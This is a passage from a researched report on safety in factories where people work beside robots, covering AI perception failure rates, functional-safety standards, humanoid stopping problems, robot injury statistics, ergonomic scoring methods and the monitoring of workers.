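| 3% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour | about 100 years |
| 50% | 0.04 per hour | 23 hours |
| 90% | 0.09 per hour | 11 hours |

If images were independent, the network would perform far better than level e requires, but if misses were heavily clustered, it would leave the assembler undetected for half a second or more about once or twice a day. Consecutive images are not independent. If she crouches behind a tray to pick up a screw, she is still behind it a tenth of a second later, and the poor view that caused the first miss will probably cause the next. The network would meet level d only if less than 3% of misses were followed by another miss, which a per-image detection rate does not measure.

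The 99.9% is also an average over the test images. Suppose a technician wears a silver heat-resistant coat absent from the training images, and the network misses him half the time. If he appears in one test image in a thousand, the average falls only from 99.9% to 99.85%, though he has hardly any protection. Unexpected conditions like this are common in factories. Reflections and dust can disrupt a robot's perception, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

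ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report reprinted in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence. A broken contactor is easier to detect because the controller can check its position against the expected one.

A plant could in principle show by testing that the rate of dangerous failures is below one per million hours, but 95% confidence would require about three million hours of representative operation without such a failure. Running day and night, one robot would take about 340 years to reach that total, and a hundred robots would take 3.4 years. Retraining the network on new pictures changes its behaviour, so much of the earlier test evidence may no longer apply.

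### A separate layer that can always stop the robot

Many designers avoid the problem by keeping the network out of the safety function. AI plans the arm's movements and may slow them when it recognises a person. A separate layer, built from rated parts such as a laser scanner and a safety controller, stops the arm whenever somebody crosses a set boundary, whatever the AI has planned. If the network misses the technician in the silver coat, the scanner still detects his legs.

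The integrator then has to calculate separation distances as if the AI were absent. An arm that moves at 1 metre per second and needs a separation of 1.1 metres still needs it even if the AI usually slows the arm much earlier, because the distance has to be enough for the scanner alone when the AI does not slow the arm. With the AI, the scanner has to act less often, so there are fewer interruptions, and any failure of the AI results in lost time.

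TR 5469 grades AI by how it is connected to safety, from level A, for AI inside a safety-related system, to level D, for AI that cannot affect a safety function. A planner that changes how often the scanner must act belongs to level C. Level C still has requirements, because a planner that keeps swinging the arm towards people makes the plant depend more on the scanner. The software may continue to learn while in use only at level D.

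The separate layer also has drawbacks. Thumm and colleagues point out that zone-based systems treat every object in the zone as a person, so a passing trolley stops production. TR 5469 notes that very simple limits can make an AI system behave much like the limiter, which removes the reason for having the AI. A stop layer covers only dangers that its sensors detect and that stopping removes. For example, a floor scanner would not detect that the planner had turned the heat sink so that its fins point at the assembler's face.

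### Proposals to certify the network itself

Supporters of certified learned components want to recover the time lost to crude sensors. Conventional scanners cannot distinguish a torso from a face, so an arm that could reach either has to keep to the much lower speed limit for the face.

Thumm and colleagues tried to give such a system a statistical guarantee. Two cameras locate the person's joints, and a network predicts where each joint will be over the next moments and how uncertain each prediction is. The researchers tested the network on recordings it had not trained on and found a limit, scaled to the predicted uncertainty, that the errors exceeded in only a tiny fraction of cases. They used this limit to draw a sphere around each predicted joint, large enough to contain the real joint with the chosen probability. The robot takes its next step only if it could still stop without touching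 a sphere.

The resulting regions had less than a seventh the volume of those based on the usual assumption that a person may move at 2 metres per second in any direction. The researchers put the rate of dangerous failures at no more than 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, just within level d. They call this "necessary but not sufficient" for the rating, partly because the figure holds only for people and movements like those in the test data. When a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs, it temporarily substitutes earlier predictions, but the team also assumed that exactly one person was present.

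The result also depends on exposure. The assembler is at her bench for the full hour, about 26 times the 2.3 minutes in the test data. If dangerous failures rise in proportion, the bound for her station becomes 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is only level a.

Opponents would keep AI out of safety functions permanently. An article in the safety magazine EHS Today states this position in its title, *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026). TR 5469 contains better technical arguments for it, although it is meant to help engineers use AI in safety functions. Engineers working on ordinary safety software trace each hazard to a written requirement and a test, but a neural network has training pictures in place of a specification. An engineer who adds pictures of silver coats cannot be sure that the network has learned what was intended, or that it still detects blue overalls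 as well as before.

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. For class II, engineers need additional methods, such as test data for every identified hazard, monitors for unfamiliar inputs, or several networks that check each other. Class III covers technology for which nobody knew of adequate methods in 2024. The caution about the two contactors also applies to using several networks, because networks trained on the same pictures may all miss the same coat. The report therefore suggests using different teams, training data and sensors.

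The technical report only gives guidance, but its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will contain requirements for use alongside existing safety standards, according to the project entry for *Artificial intelligence* from DIN, the German standards body. The series covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional functions that guard an AI system. Its third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed in April 2026, according to the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

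For now, the separate layer is the better choice for the assembler's bench. Much of the arm's delay occurs while the assembler is driving screws, so better perception would increase output only slightly, and a missed detection could injure her. Certified perception is more useful where the robot does most of the work and people come and go. Thumm and colleagues' low-exposure result is at least relevant in that setting.

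### When cutting the power is dangerous

Both approaches assume that the robot can stop safely. In a safe state, the hazard is gone or under control, and the machine must be able to reach that state from any point in its work and stay there. A saw is in a safe state when its blade has stopped and its power is off. An industrial arm is nearly as simple, because springs clamp its brakes when the power fails.

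A gripper that holds a heat sink by suction or with an electromagnet drops it when the power fails. A spring can keep a gripper closed, but that is unsafe if the gripper has caught somebody's finger. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, writes more generally that stopping halfway through an action can create new risks. He recommends that engineers approve an exit for each action in advance. Then, at random moments, they should withdraw the robot's permission to act and compare what it does with the approved exit.

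Electrical safety rules define three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power, and a category 2 stop also brings it to rest under control but leaves the power on. A two-legged robot in mid-stride needs a controlled stop, because a category 0 stop makes it fall. If a 60-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules, while the 12-kilogram arm moving at its speed limit for chest contact has 2 joules of kinetic energy. A falling robot can also hit someone standing as far away as the robot is tall.

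The safe state for a walking robot is a balanced standstill, which lasts only while its motors, sensors and balancing software keep working. The Siemens engineers call this mismatch with ordinary safety engineering the "fail-passive gap". They built a cell to find out where existing methods stop working.

In the cell, a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid robot, carries one-inch cubes between two stations in an area of 3 by 1.5 metres. Conveyors enclose most of the area and a light curtain guards the open side. If someone crosses the curtain or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends a stop command by radio. The robot also stands still if the radio link fails, and it resumes only after somebody resets the system by hand. It has its own laser-based obstacle stop, but the engineers did not rely on it in the safety assessment.

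The engineers could assess the stop function up to the point where the command leaves the safety controller. A computer without a safety rating then receives the command, and the balancing software carries it out. Nobody has a failure rate for these last steps, so the stop function as a whole has no performance level, however good the light curtain is. The engineers tentatively compare the stop to stop category 1. Category 2 seems closer as long as the robot needs power to stay up, unless it can sit down or lock its legs before the power is cut.

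Stopping time is another difficulty. A robot on one foot may have to finish its step before it can stand still. If this takes an extra half second, a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second covers another 0.8 metres, and the separation distance has to grow by at least that much. Some researchers train a network to predict whether the robot can still stop safely and to intervene while it still can. The Siemens engineers point out that this provides only a probability, not a guarantee that a certifier could accept.

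For a walking robot, the separate layer can therefore trigger a stop but cannot carry it out by itself. If the balancing software is a trained network, as it often is, the plant again depends on a learned component for safety. A wide wheeled base that stays upright without power avoids this dependence, but it cannot use stairs or narrow aisles.

### The unfinished standard for balancing robots

Existing standards do not fully cover walking robots. BSI, the British standards body, published a proposal for a new one. According to the proposal, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of mobility, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots. ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, does not cover industrial sites.

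The new standard is ISO 25785-1. Novanta, a component maker that sits on the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so publication is due around mid-2028. The standard has reached the committee draft stage, at which national committees comment on the text, according to ISO's entry for *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. A wider vote and final approval come later. DIN lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

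The draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether on legs, wheels or anything else, in workplaces closed to the public. It excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely, as well as loads such as molten metal. It also covers only the robot itself. A later Part 2 will cover integrating the robot into a workplace, but the ISO entry gives no date for it. Factories will miss that part most, since so much of the danger comes from how the robot is used. Novanta says a central challenge is avoiding overly prescriptive requirements, because the rules have to be clear enough to ensure safety but flexible enough for rapid advances in AI-driven control.

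China is preparing its own rules. Xinhua reported in August 2026 that a draft plan calls for at least 100 humanoid robot standards by 2028, including requirements for industrial work. On 2 December the industry ministry announced a week of public comment on plans for several mandatory standards. 周 and 张 (2026) list mechanical and electrical safety among them in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*. The comments concern whether to start these projects, so binding technical limits are still some way off.

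### Humanoid robots in factories in late 2026

Manufacturers are moving ahead before the standards are ready. The market research firm Counterpoint projects that makers will ship more than 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026). That is about one for every hundred industrial robots in operation, and it includes robots for laboratories, shows and homes. Xinhua reports that China's government wants regular use in selected workplaces by the end of 2026 and the capacity to deploy robots by the ten thousand. These are goals, so they give little indication of how many robots do useful factory work.

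The Siemens engineers say that Agility Robotics' Digit, Apptronik's Apollo and Figure's robots are in industrial pilots. In Italy, Generative Bionics plans to test its Gene.01 robot in a working Fincantieri shipyard in early 2027. The robot has a skin that senses touch and proximity, and safety controls independent of its AI. The company expects a commercial launch between 2028 and 2030.

Sites differ on whether people may enter the robot's area, but separation still appears to be normal. In October, Koetsier (2026) predicted in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that humanoid robots would leave their cages within 18 months, which implies that many were still caged. His prediction rests largely on manufacturers' plans and orders. A successful pilot behind a fence suggests that the robot can do the job but provides hardly any evidence that a person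 could safely stand beside it.

The Siemens cell is a more useful precedent because its engineers published which parts of the stop they could rate for safety and which they could not. People may reach across the cell's open side, but the robot has to stop when they do. An integrator who wants the assembler to work next to a walking robot would need a failure rate for the balanced standstill, the longest stopping time from any point in a stride, and an explanation of what happens if the robot falls anyway. The last is much easier to provide if people are kept farther away than the robot can reach when it falls, or if a barrier is strong enough to hold it.

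## Injury records and physical strain

Engineers calculate separation distances, force limits and failure rates before a robot starts work. Accident records show how people get hurt afterwards, and many of the recorded deaths and injuries happened while someone was repairing a robot, clearing a jam or dealing with another fault. The records contain much less about the damage that builds up over years of lifting, reaching and twisting, so ergonomists estimate that risk from workers' postures and the loads they handle.

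### What people were doing when robots injured them

A robot first killed a worker in the United States in 1979, at a car plant. The arm, which fetched parts, struck the worker and kept running, and nobody found the victim for half an hour. Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, describes this case and counts 41 later deaths from a national census of fatal work injuries. Of the 41 deaths, 32 were in manufacturing, 34 involved a robot that was fixed in place, and 32 occurred when a robot moving under its own power hit the worker.

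The descriptions mention maintenance in 24 of the 41 deaths. They specify the type of maintenance in 17 cases, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Such jobs bring people into the cell when the robot may be stationary but powered on. In one case that Layne describes, a laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was trying to pull debris from it. In another, an injection moulding machine began its cycle while someone was on top of the robot looking for tools.

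The usual precaution is lockout, in which the worker switches off the power and secures the switch with a personal padlock so that neither a colleague nor a sensor signal can restart the machine. A door interlock, which stops the machine when the door opens, is no substitute, because closing the door from the inside can remove that protection. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot accidents, describes a worker who went into a machine while troubleshooting a laser in February 2019 and closed the interlocked door. The robot arm struck the worker and ruptured their intestines.

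Korean accident figures are closer to Layne's than their labels suggest. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, collected 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019. Of these, 46% happened during operation, 43% during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. But Lee, Shin and Lim explain that the workers injured during operation were also doing abnormal jobs, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot. Layne counts clearing a jam, a similar task, as maintenance.

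Lee and colleagues put the direct cause of 237 of the accidents down to unsafe behaviour, such as entering a dangerous area. That label is of limited use to an integrator, because the risk assessment is supposed to cover foreseeable misuse. If a full stop and restart takes ten minutes and the line has a quota, somebody can be expected to reach in while the robot is running. A design that lets workers clear jams from outside the cell, or restart quickly after a full stop, would address this behaviour without relying on workers to be more careful. The researchers also looked for deeper causes and examined three risk assessments from Korean electronics firms. One listed 27 hazards, including 21 mechanical, four electrical and two ergonomic. None of the three considered operators' characteristics, such as their mental capability or state of mind.

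Most robot accidents are not fatal. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that American employers sent to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) from 2015 to 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet. Pinching was among the most common mechanisms of injury with stationary robots, according to *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*. Employers have to report amputations and hospital admissions, so the reports include severed fingertips but generally omit injuries such as bruised ribs. Even so, hands and fingers were also the most frequently injured part in the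 Korean records, which use different criteria, at 31%.

Pinched fingers are clamping injuries, and they are far more serious than the slight pain the contact limits allow. Sanders and colleagues therefore recommend guards and collision avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs. A sensor that reliably detects a torso at the edge of the cell may not help a worker whose fingers are already in the gripper.

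### How few records identify collaborative applications

These figures do not measure how dangerous it is to work beside a cobot. The American census of deaths had no separate injury code for robots, so Layne searched the written descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless". He would have missed a death if the description used "manipulator" instead, and he believes his count is too low. Most of the cases he found appeared to involve traditional industrial robots, but few cobots were in use for most of the period, so this does not show that cobots are safer.

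The descriptions also became more detailed. They included the type of robot in 53% of the deaths from 1992 to 2004 and in 91% from 2005 to 2017. Over the same periods, the share of deaths linked to maintenance rose from 42% to 73%. Some of that rise probably reflects the fuller descriptions, so it is weak evidence that maintenance became more dangerous.

*Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), the largest American collection of robot injuries, identified 1,076 claims and classified 75.7% of them as collaborative. Many of these claims must involve people working close to conventional robots rather than cobots, which were still a small minority of new robots in 2024. The researchers applied the term "collaborative" to tasks such as assembly, material handling, inspection and welding, and they had only one to three sentences about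 each accident. In 55% of the claims, they could not tell whether the robot was in a cage.

The Ohio data are more informative about ordinary injuries. In 85% of the claims, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than a week of work. Cuts and bruises were the most common diagnoses. At least 98 claims came from temporary agency workers in factories, who may know the site less well and have had less training than permanent staff.

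The number of claims fell by about half over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards contributed. The data can't confirm this. The researchers could count claims but not calculate rates, because they lacked reliable employee numbers for all employers. Most very large employers in Ohio insure themselves, so the data leave out many of the workplaces with the most robots. Manufacturing claims fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020, but 2020 was also the first year of the pandemic.

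Universal Robots' *Improvements in Robot Application Safety*, written by an engineer at the cobot maker, gives an accident rate based on data from Germany's accident insurer. In 2020 there was one accident that caused at least three days' absence for about every 2,300 industrial robots, and the rate had been falling by 6 to 7% a year. In 2018, robots were involved in 169 of the 35,732 such accidents with stationary machinery. The company presents this as a good record, and it probably is for industrial robots as a whole. However, the rate includes fenced robots that people rarely approach. Injuries per hour of shared work would be a more useful figure for an assembler who reaches towards a robot arm several times a minute.

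To calculate that figure, somebody would need to record the hours and the type of application. NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, argues in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types* that a standard classification for robot injuries would help investigators find cases. Suresh and colleagues suggest adding the robot's model number to accident reports. A model number alone would not identify a collaborative application, so accident reports should also include whether the robot was moving, whether there was a fence and what the worker was trying to do.

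### Robot adoption and injury rates

Accident records include the injuries that robots cause but not the ones they prevent. For example, a robot arm that takes over the loading of a press removes the chance that the press will crush a worker's hand. To account for prevented injuries, economists compare injury rates between places with more robots and places with fewer.

Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial robots, Workers' safety, and health*, combined US workplace injury records with a measure of robot exposure in each commuting zone, an area where most people both live and work. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation, about 1.3 robots per 1,000 workers, reduced injuries by about 1.2 cases per 100 workers a year. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported a fall in injuries of 16% overall and 28% in manufacturing, with no detectable effect in sectors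 less exposed to robots. This contrast supports the view that robots caused the fall, because a general improvement in regional safety would probably have reduced injuries in those sectors too.

The lower injury rate could have other explanations. The study measures robot exposure by area, so it can't establish whether a particular injured worker's employer had a robot. Plants that can afford robots may also buy better guards and ventilation. More importantly, the injury rate falls if robots replace people in the most dangerous jobs, even if none of the remaining jobs becomes safer. The rate doesn't include any harm from unemployment. The American areas with more robot exposure also had more deaths from drugs and alcohol and more mental health problems.

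German data help with part of this problem because they track the same people over time. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure to robots reduced the physical intensity of a person's job by 4% and disability by 5%, with no significant effect on mental health. Fixed traits such as a worker's build or upbringing cannot explain these changes. The result is therefore better evidence that robots make work physically lighter, although some of the benefit may come from people changing jobs rather than from robots.

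Studies of warehouses suggest a less favourable trade-off. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran analysed more than 140 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020. Severe injuries were 40% lower with robots, but less serious ones rose sharply, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), a summary from Greenwood's employer, George Mason University, describes the result as a reshuffling of risk.

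One plausible explanation is that robots bring the shelves to the worker. She no longer walks long distances among carts and forklifts, but she stands in one place and repeats the same reach many more times an hour. George Mason University mentions productivity gains of two to four times from warehouse automation. If a worker handles three times as many items per shift and her injuries per item fall by half, she still has 50% more injuries per shift.

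Brookings' *Keeping workers safe in the automation revolution* cites another analysis, in which Amazon's injury rates were especially high at sites with robots. This does not necessarily contradict the 40% reduction, since total injuries can rise while severe ones fall. A simple comparison of sites also mixes the effect of robots with those of building size, products and work quotas. Employers also partly determine which injuries count as severe, because giving an injured worker light duties can turn a case with lost days into one without. All these warehouses belong to a single company, so the percentages cannot be assumed to hold in factories.

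The effect of robots on injuries may also change over time. Brookings notes that inexperience with robots can temporarily raise the risk, and Suresh and colleagues cite research from developing countries in which injuries increased in the first years of robot use and fell later. Comparing only the year before installation with the year after could therefore make robots seem safer or more dangerous than they are in the long run.

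### Scoring posture

About a fifth of the Ohio claims came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts or repeatedly loading and unloading a robot. The median cost of these claims was $885, compared with $508 for contact injuries. The claims probably undercount strain that builds up slowly, because a worker with a sore shoulder has no accident date to report and may never connect the pain with the robot. Lorenzini, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2023), in *Ergonomic human-robot collaboration in industry*, report that about three in five workers in the European Union have a disorder of the muscles, joints or tendons.

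Ergonomists score the work so that they can change it before anyone is injured. Rapid Upper Limb Assessment (RULA) is a common method for seated and bench work. An observer gives each body part points according to its angle, looks up two subtotals in printed tables, adds points for load and repetition, and combines the results into a final score from 1 to 7. A score of 1 or 2 is acceptable. A score of 3 or 4 means the observer should investigate further, 5 or 6 means the employer should change the work soon, and 7 means the employer should change it immediately.

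Suppose the assembler takes a light heat sink five times a minute. The table compares reaching for it in a tray across the bench with taking it from a robot that holds it in front of her.

| Item | Reaching to the tray | Taking it from the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Upper arm | raised 60°: 3 points | raised 15°: 1 point |
| Forearm | elbow nearly straight: 2 | elbow at a right angle: 1 |
| Wrist | bent 10°: 2 | bent 10°: 2 |
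| Wrist rotation | none: 1 | none: 1 |
| Neck | bent 15°: 2 | bent 15°: 2 |
| Trunk | bent 22°: 3 | upright: 1 |
| Legs | supported: 1 | supported: 1 |
| Arm and wrist, with 1 point for repetition | 5 | 3 |
| Neck, trunk and legs, with 1 point for repetition | 5 | 3 |
| Final score | 6 | 3 |

The robot improves the station's rating from "change soon" to "investigate further". The rating is still outside the acceptable range because the assembler repeats the movement more than four times a minute, which adds a point to both subtotals. Without those points, her score would be 2.

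Rapid Entire Body Assessment (REBA) works similarly but is better suited to standing, bending and lifting. It gives more weight to the legs and accounts for how well the worker can grip the load. Scores range from 1 to 15, and 8 or more means high risk.

Both methods are cheap and don't get in the worker's way. Lorenzini and colleagues also list the methods' weaknesses: they suit fairly static or repetitive jobs, require a trained observer, and may give different scores with different observers. The methods assess outward posture and load, not the resulting forces inside the body.

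### The lifting equation

For lifting with both hands, NIOSH developed an equation that gives a recommended weight limit. It starts with 23 kilograms, the limit for a lift under ideal conditions, and reduces this by six multipliers:

Limit = 23 kg × reach × height × travel × twist × frequency × grip

Each multiplier is 1 when conditions are ideal and smaller when they are not. The lifting index is the actual weight divided by the limit. At an index of 1 or less, nearly all healthy workers should be able to do the job for a shift without a higher risk of back pain. As the index rises above 1, the job becomes risky for a growing share of them.

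Suppose a worker at another station lifts 15-kilogram transformers from a low pallet to a surface one metre high. Her hands start 50 centimetres in front of her ankles and 30 centimetres above the floor, and she twists by 45°. She lifts one transformer a minute for most of the shift. The plant then installs a robot that holds each transformer close to her body, 75 centimetres above the floor, so that she raises it only 25 centimetres and does not twist. The plant later uses the robot to raise the pace to four transformers a minute.

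| Multiplier | How to calculate it | From the pallet | From the robot | Robot, faster pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 25 ÷ reach in cm | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Height | 1 − 0.003 × distance in cm above or below 75 cm | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Travel | 0.82 + 4.5 ÷ vertical travel in cm | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Twist | 1 − 0.0032 × angle in degrees | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frequency | printed table | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
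| Grip | printed table; good handles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Limit** | 23 kg × all six | **5.6 kg** | **17.3 kg** | **10.4 kg** |
| **Index** | 15 kg ÷ limit | **2.7** | **0.9** | **1.4** |

Reach matters most in this example. If the plant only moved the pallet so that the worker's hands started 25 centimetres from her ankles, the index would fall from 2.7 to 1.3. If it corrected the height, travel and twist but left the reach at 50 centimetres, the index would still be 1.7. A robot can bring the part closer, but a lift table or a narrower pallet may do it for much less money. A robot holding the part that close can also reach her chest, so it has to move more slowly.

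The faster pace cancels much of the benefit. The worker now lifts 3.6 tonnes an hour instead of 0.9, and the index is back above 1 even though every lift is ideal. With the robot in place, the plant can handle up to about two transformers a minute before the index exceeds 1. A similar trade-off may explain the warehouse results, in which each movement becomes easier but workers make many more of them. A plant that wants its robot to reduce strain therefore has to control the pace as well as the layout. Pace also affects stress, which the equation leaves out.

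The equation is also not meant for one-handed lifting, seated lifting, pushing or carrying, so it does not apply to the assembler's heat sink. It assumes that the worker picks up the load from a fixed place. If a robot hands over the load and lets go too early or too late, the worker's back may have to absorb a jerk that the equation's multipliers do not account for.

### Trials of robots that share the load

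Scores like these are predictions, so some researchers have measured the effects on workers' muscles. For *Interdisciplinary evaluation of a robot physically collaborating with workers*, Cherubini, Navarro and colleagues (2023) recreated a job from Hankamp, a Dutch gear manufacturer, in their laboratory. At the factory, workers lift gears of up to 20 kilograms out of a bin, fix them in a machine and later hold them in one hand while brushing off rough edges. In the trial, a wheeled robot with two arms lifted a 5.3-kilogram gear from the bin, held it in the air while the person brushed it, and then put it away. Eleven people did the job three times with the robot and three times without.

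Electrodes on the skin recorded the activity of six muscles in the right arm and shoulder during the brushing. The team compared it with a limit that depends on how much of the work cycle a muscle is active:

Highest acceptable effort = 100% × (0.066 − 0.143 × ln D)

Here effort is a percentage of the muscle's maximum strength, D is the share of the cycle during which the muscle exerts force, and ln is the natural logarithm. The limit is 40% of maximum strength for a muscle that works for a tenth of the cycle, 17% for half the cycle and 8% for nine tenths. This is why holding a fairly light gear can be more tiring than briefly lifting a heavy one.

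When the robot held the gear, the participants' muscles stayed below 5% of their maximum for almost the whole task. The change was significant in five of the six muscles, all except the one at the front of the shoulder. The robot completed its part of the job in 32 of 33 trials.

The robot lengthened the whole process from 52 to 92 seconds because it moved slowly between the bins and the table. The brushing itself took about 12 seconds either way. Hankamp could accept the delay because it makes only one such gear about every nine minutes. On a line that needs a part every minute, the same robot would be a bottleneck, and managers would have a reason to bypass it.

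Cherubini and colleagues conclude that the robot removes the risk of overload as measured by this method, but the evidence does not support so strong a conclusion for a working factory. The participants were 28 years old on average, had no history of muscle or joint disorders, and handled one gear that weighed about a quarter as much as the heaviest ones. They did the job for minutes, and the electrodes were on the arm and shoulder, so the trial did not measure strain on the back. It shows that a robot can relieve the arm during a holding task, which is useful, but it does not show that fewer workers will be injured.

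Evidence from factories is harder to interpret. *Empowering Social Sustainability Through Human centered HRC* (Lario, Fraile and colleagues, 2024) describes a European project with pilots in furniture, electronics and brewing. At the brewery, an operator loads 22.7-kilogram sacks of hazardous filter powder at an average of three a minute. If he lifted them by hand for more than two hours, the lifting index would be at least 1.8, even with ideal reach and height. He already has a vacuum lifter for the weight, so a robot that took over the lifter would mainly spare him the repeated guiding movements and the exposure to leaking powder.

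The project aims to reduce physical discomfort at the brewery by 30%, as measured by questionnaires and heart rate before and after the change. The paper's conclusion refers to "tangible benefits", but its figures are targets, not results. If the researchers carry out the planned comparison, they will also need to report the pace of work, since discomfort could fall simply because workers handle fewer sacks.

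Suresh and colleagues mention a review of 63 case studies in which small manufacturers introduced robots and other automation. In most cases the equipment reduced the risk factors for muscle and joint disorders and improved productivity. The firms had received grants to buy the equipment and wrote the case studies themselves, so they had some reason to report success. The cases support the laboratory finding that robots can take over harmful movements, but they are weak evidence of how often an average purchase will have that effect.

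### Cameras that score posture

An ergonomist can watch a station for an hour, but the work may be different on the night shift or when parts arrive late. Developers have therefore tried to automate the scoring. In a typical camera system, an AI model finds the worker's joints in each image, and software calculates the joint angles and assigns the RULA or REBA points. The results can go to an engineer, to the worker as a warning, or to a robot that adjusts how high it holds a part.

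No single accuracy figure applies to all such systems, because accuracy depends on the camera's position, the lighting, the clothing and whether the bench hides the hips or hands. A small error in an angle can also change the score a lot. In the example above, the assembler bends 22° to reach the tray and scores 6. If the camera system measures 19°, her trunk gets 2 points instead of 3 and the final score drops to 4, which changes the advice from "change soon" to "investigate further". If the measurements followed a bell curve centred on the true angle, with a standard deviation of 5°, the system would put her below the 20° boundary about a third of the time.

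Averaging over many images reduces random errors, but it doesn't correct for a badly placed camera, which may underestimate the same angle all day. A buyer should therefore ask for a test at the actual station that compares the system's scores with those of trained observers and body-worn motion sensors. The share of harmful postures that the system identifies is a better measure than overall agreement. If 90% of the images show harmless postures, a program that rates everything as harmless agrees with the experts 90% of the time without identifying any harmful ones.

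Camera systems would miss some of the risk even if they measured joint angles perfectly. A worker can hold an empty box and a full one in the same posture, and the system will give both the same score unless somebody enters the weight. Lorenzini and colleagues point out that automating the worksheets does not remove their main limitation. Camera scoring is therefore most useful for finding the moments in a shift that an ergonomist should examine, and less reliable for judging whether a job is safe.

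Some strain can be estimated without a camera. In the gear trial, the robot's own sensors measured how much power each participant transferred to it during the brushing. Participants who transferred more power also tended to use their biceps more, with a correlation of 0.82. Cherubini and colleagues suggest that robots could one day assess strain this way. The trial had only 11 participants and the correlation compares their averages, so it does not yet show that a robot could detect one person's growing fatigue during a shift.

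### The objection to monitoring workers

Workers have good reason to be wary of a system that measures their bodies all day. A camera that records how far an assembler bends also records when she arrives, how fast she works and how often she leaves the bench. A manager could respond to a rising strain score by redesigning her station or by deciding that she is no longer fit to work there. The scores can also shift responsibility for the strain onto her, since warning her to bend less is cheaper than redesigning the station. If she expects the data to count against her, she may work differently in front of the camera, which would make the scores inaccurate. Suresh and colleagues note that fear of retaliation already keeps some injured workers from filing claims.

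Supporters reply that the alternative is often no assessment, so a bad workstation goes unnoticed until a worker is injured. To collect less data about individuals, the software can calculate joint angles inside the camera and delete the images at once, and the plant can report scores by station rather than by person.

These measures help but don't fully answer the objection. People move in characteristic ways, so a long record of joint angles may identify someone even without an image of their face. Reporting by station still identifies the worker when only one person works there on each shift, as at the assembler's bench. Technical limits also offer little protection if the company can change the settings later, so the workers or their representatives need a say in who may use the data and for what.

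How much monitoring is justified depends on its purpose. An ergonomist redesigning the bench needs a few recorded work cycles from several volunteers on different shifts, and the plant can then take the camera down. A robot that adapts to each worker needs continuous measurements, but the software can delete them once it has set the next handover height. Neither purpose requires a permanent record of one person's movements, and an employer who wants to keep one should have to justify it separately.

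## Mental workload, stress and pace of work

Posture scores and the lifting equation don't measure the mental demands of work. A robot arm that holds each heat sink close to the assembler spares her shoulder, but she has to follow its movements, be ready when it arrives and keep up with it. Mental workload is the share of a person's attention and thinking capacity that a task uses. Stress is the response of body and mind when demands threaten to exceed a person's ability to cope. The two often rise together, but an absorbing task can take all her attention without distressing her, and a robot arm that swings close to her face can frighten her even when the task needs little thought.

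### How researchers measure mental workload

The most common instrument is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, the worker rates its mental, physical and temporal demand (time pressure), as well as her own performance, effort and frustration. Many researchers average the six ratings. Suppose the assembler gives 30 out of 100 for mental demand, 20 for physical demand, 85 for time pressure, 25 for performance (where a high number means a poor one), 50 for effort and 60 for frustration. Her average is 45. A colleague who gives 45 for all six gets the same score, but only the assembler's ratings point to a problem with the pace.

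The questionnaire also depends on memory and cannot show when the work became too much, so researchers add measures they can take during the task.

| Measure | What it records | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Heart-rate variability | Differences between successive heartbeats, which usually shrink under strain | Lifting, walking and talking change them too |
| Skin conductance | Sweat on the skin, as a slowly changing level and as brief peaks | Heat and movement; excitement and fear look alike |
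| Brain activity | Electrical signals at the scalp (EEG), or blood oxygen near the brain's surface (fNIRS) | Head and muscle movements; the equipment is awkward to wear at work |
| Eye tracking | Width of the pupils and how widely the gaze wanders | Light changes the pupils; a task with many parts spreads the gaze |
| Performance on a second task | Missed or slow responses, for example to beeps, during the main job | The beeps add load, and people may attend to them instead of the job |

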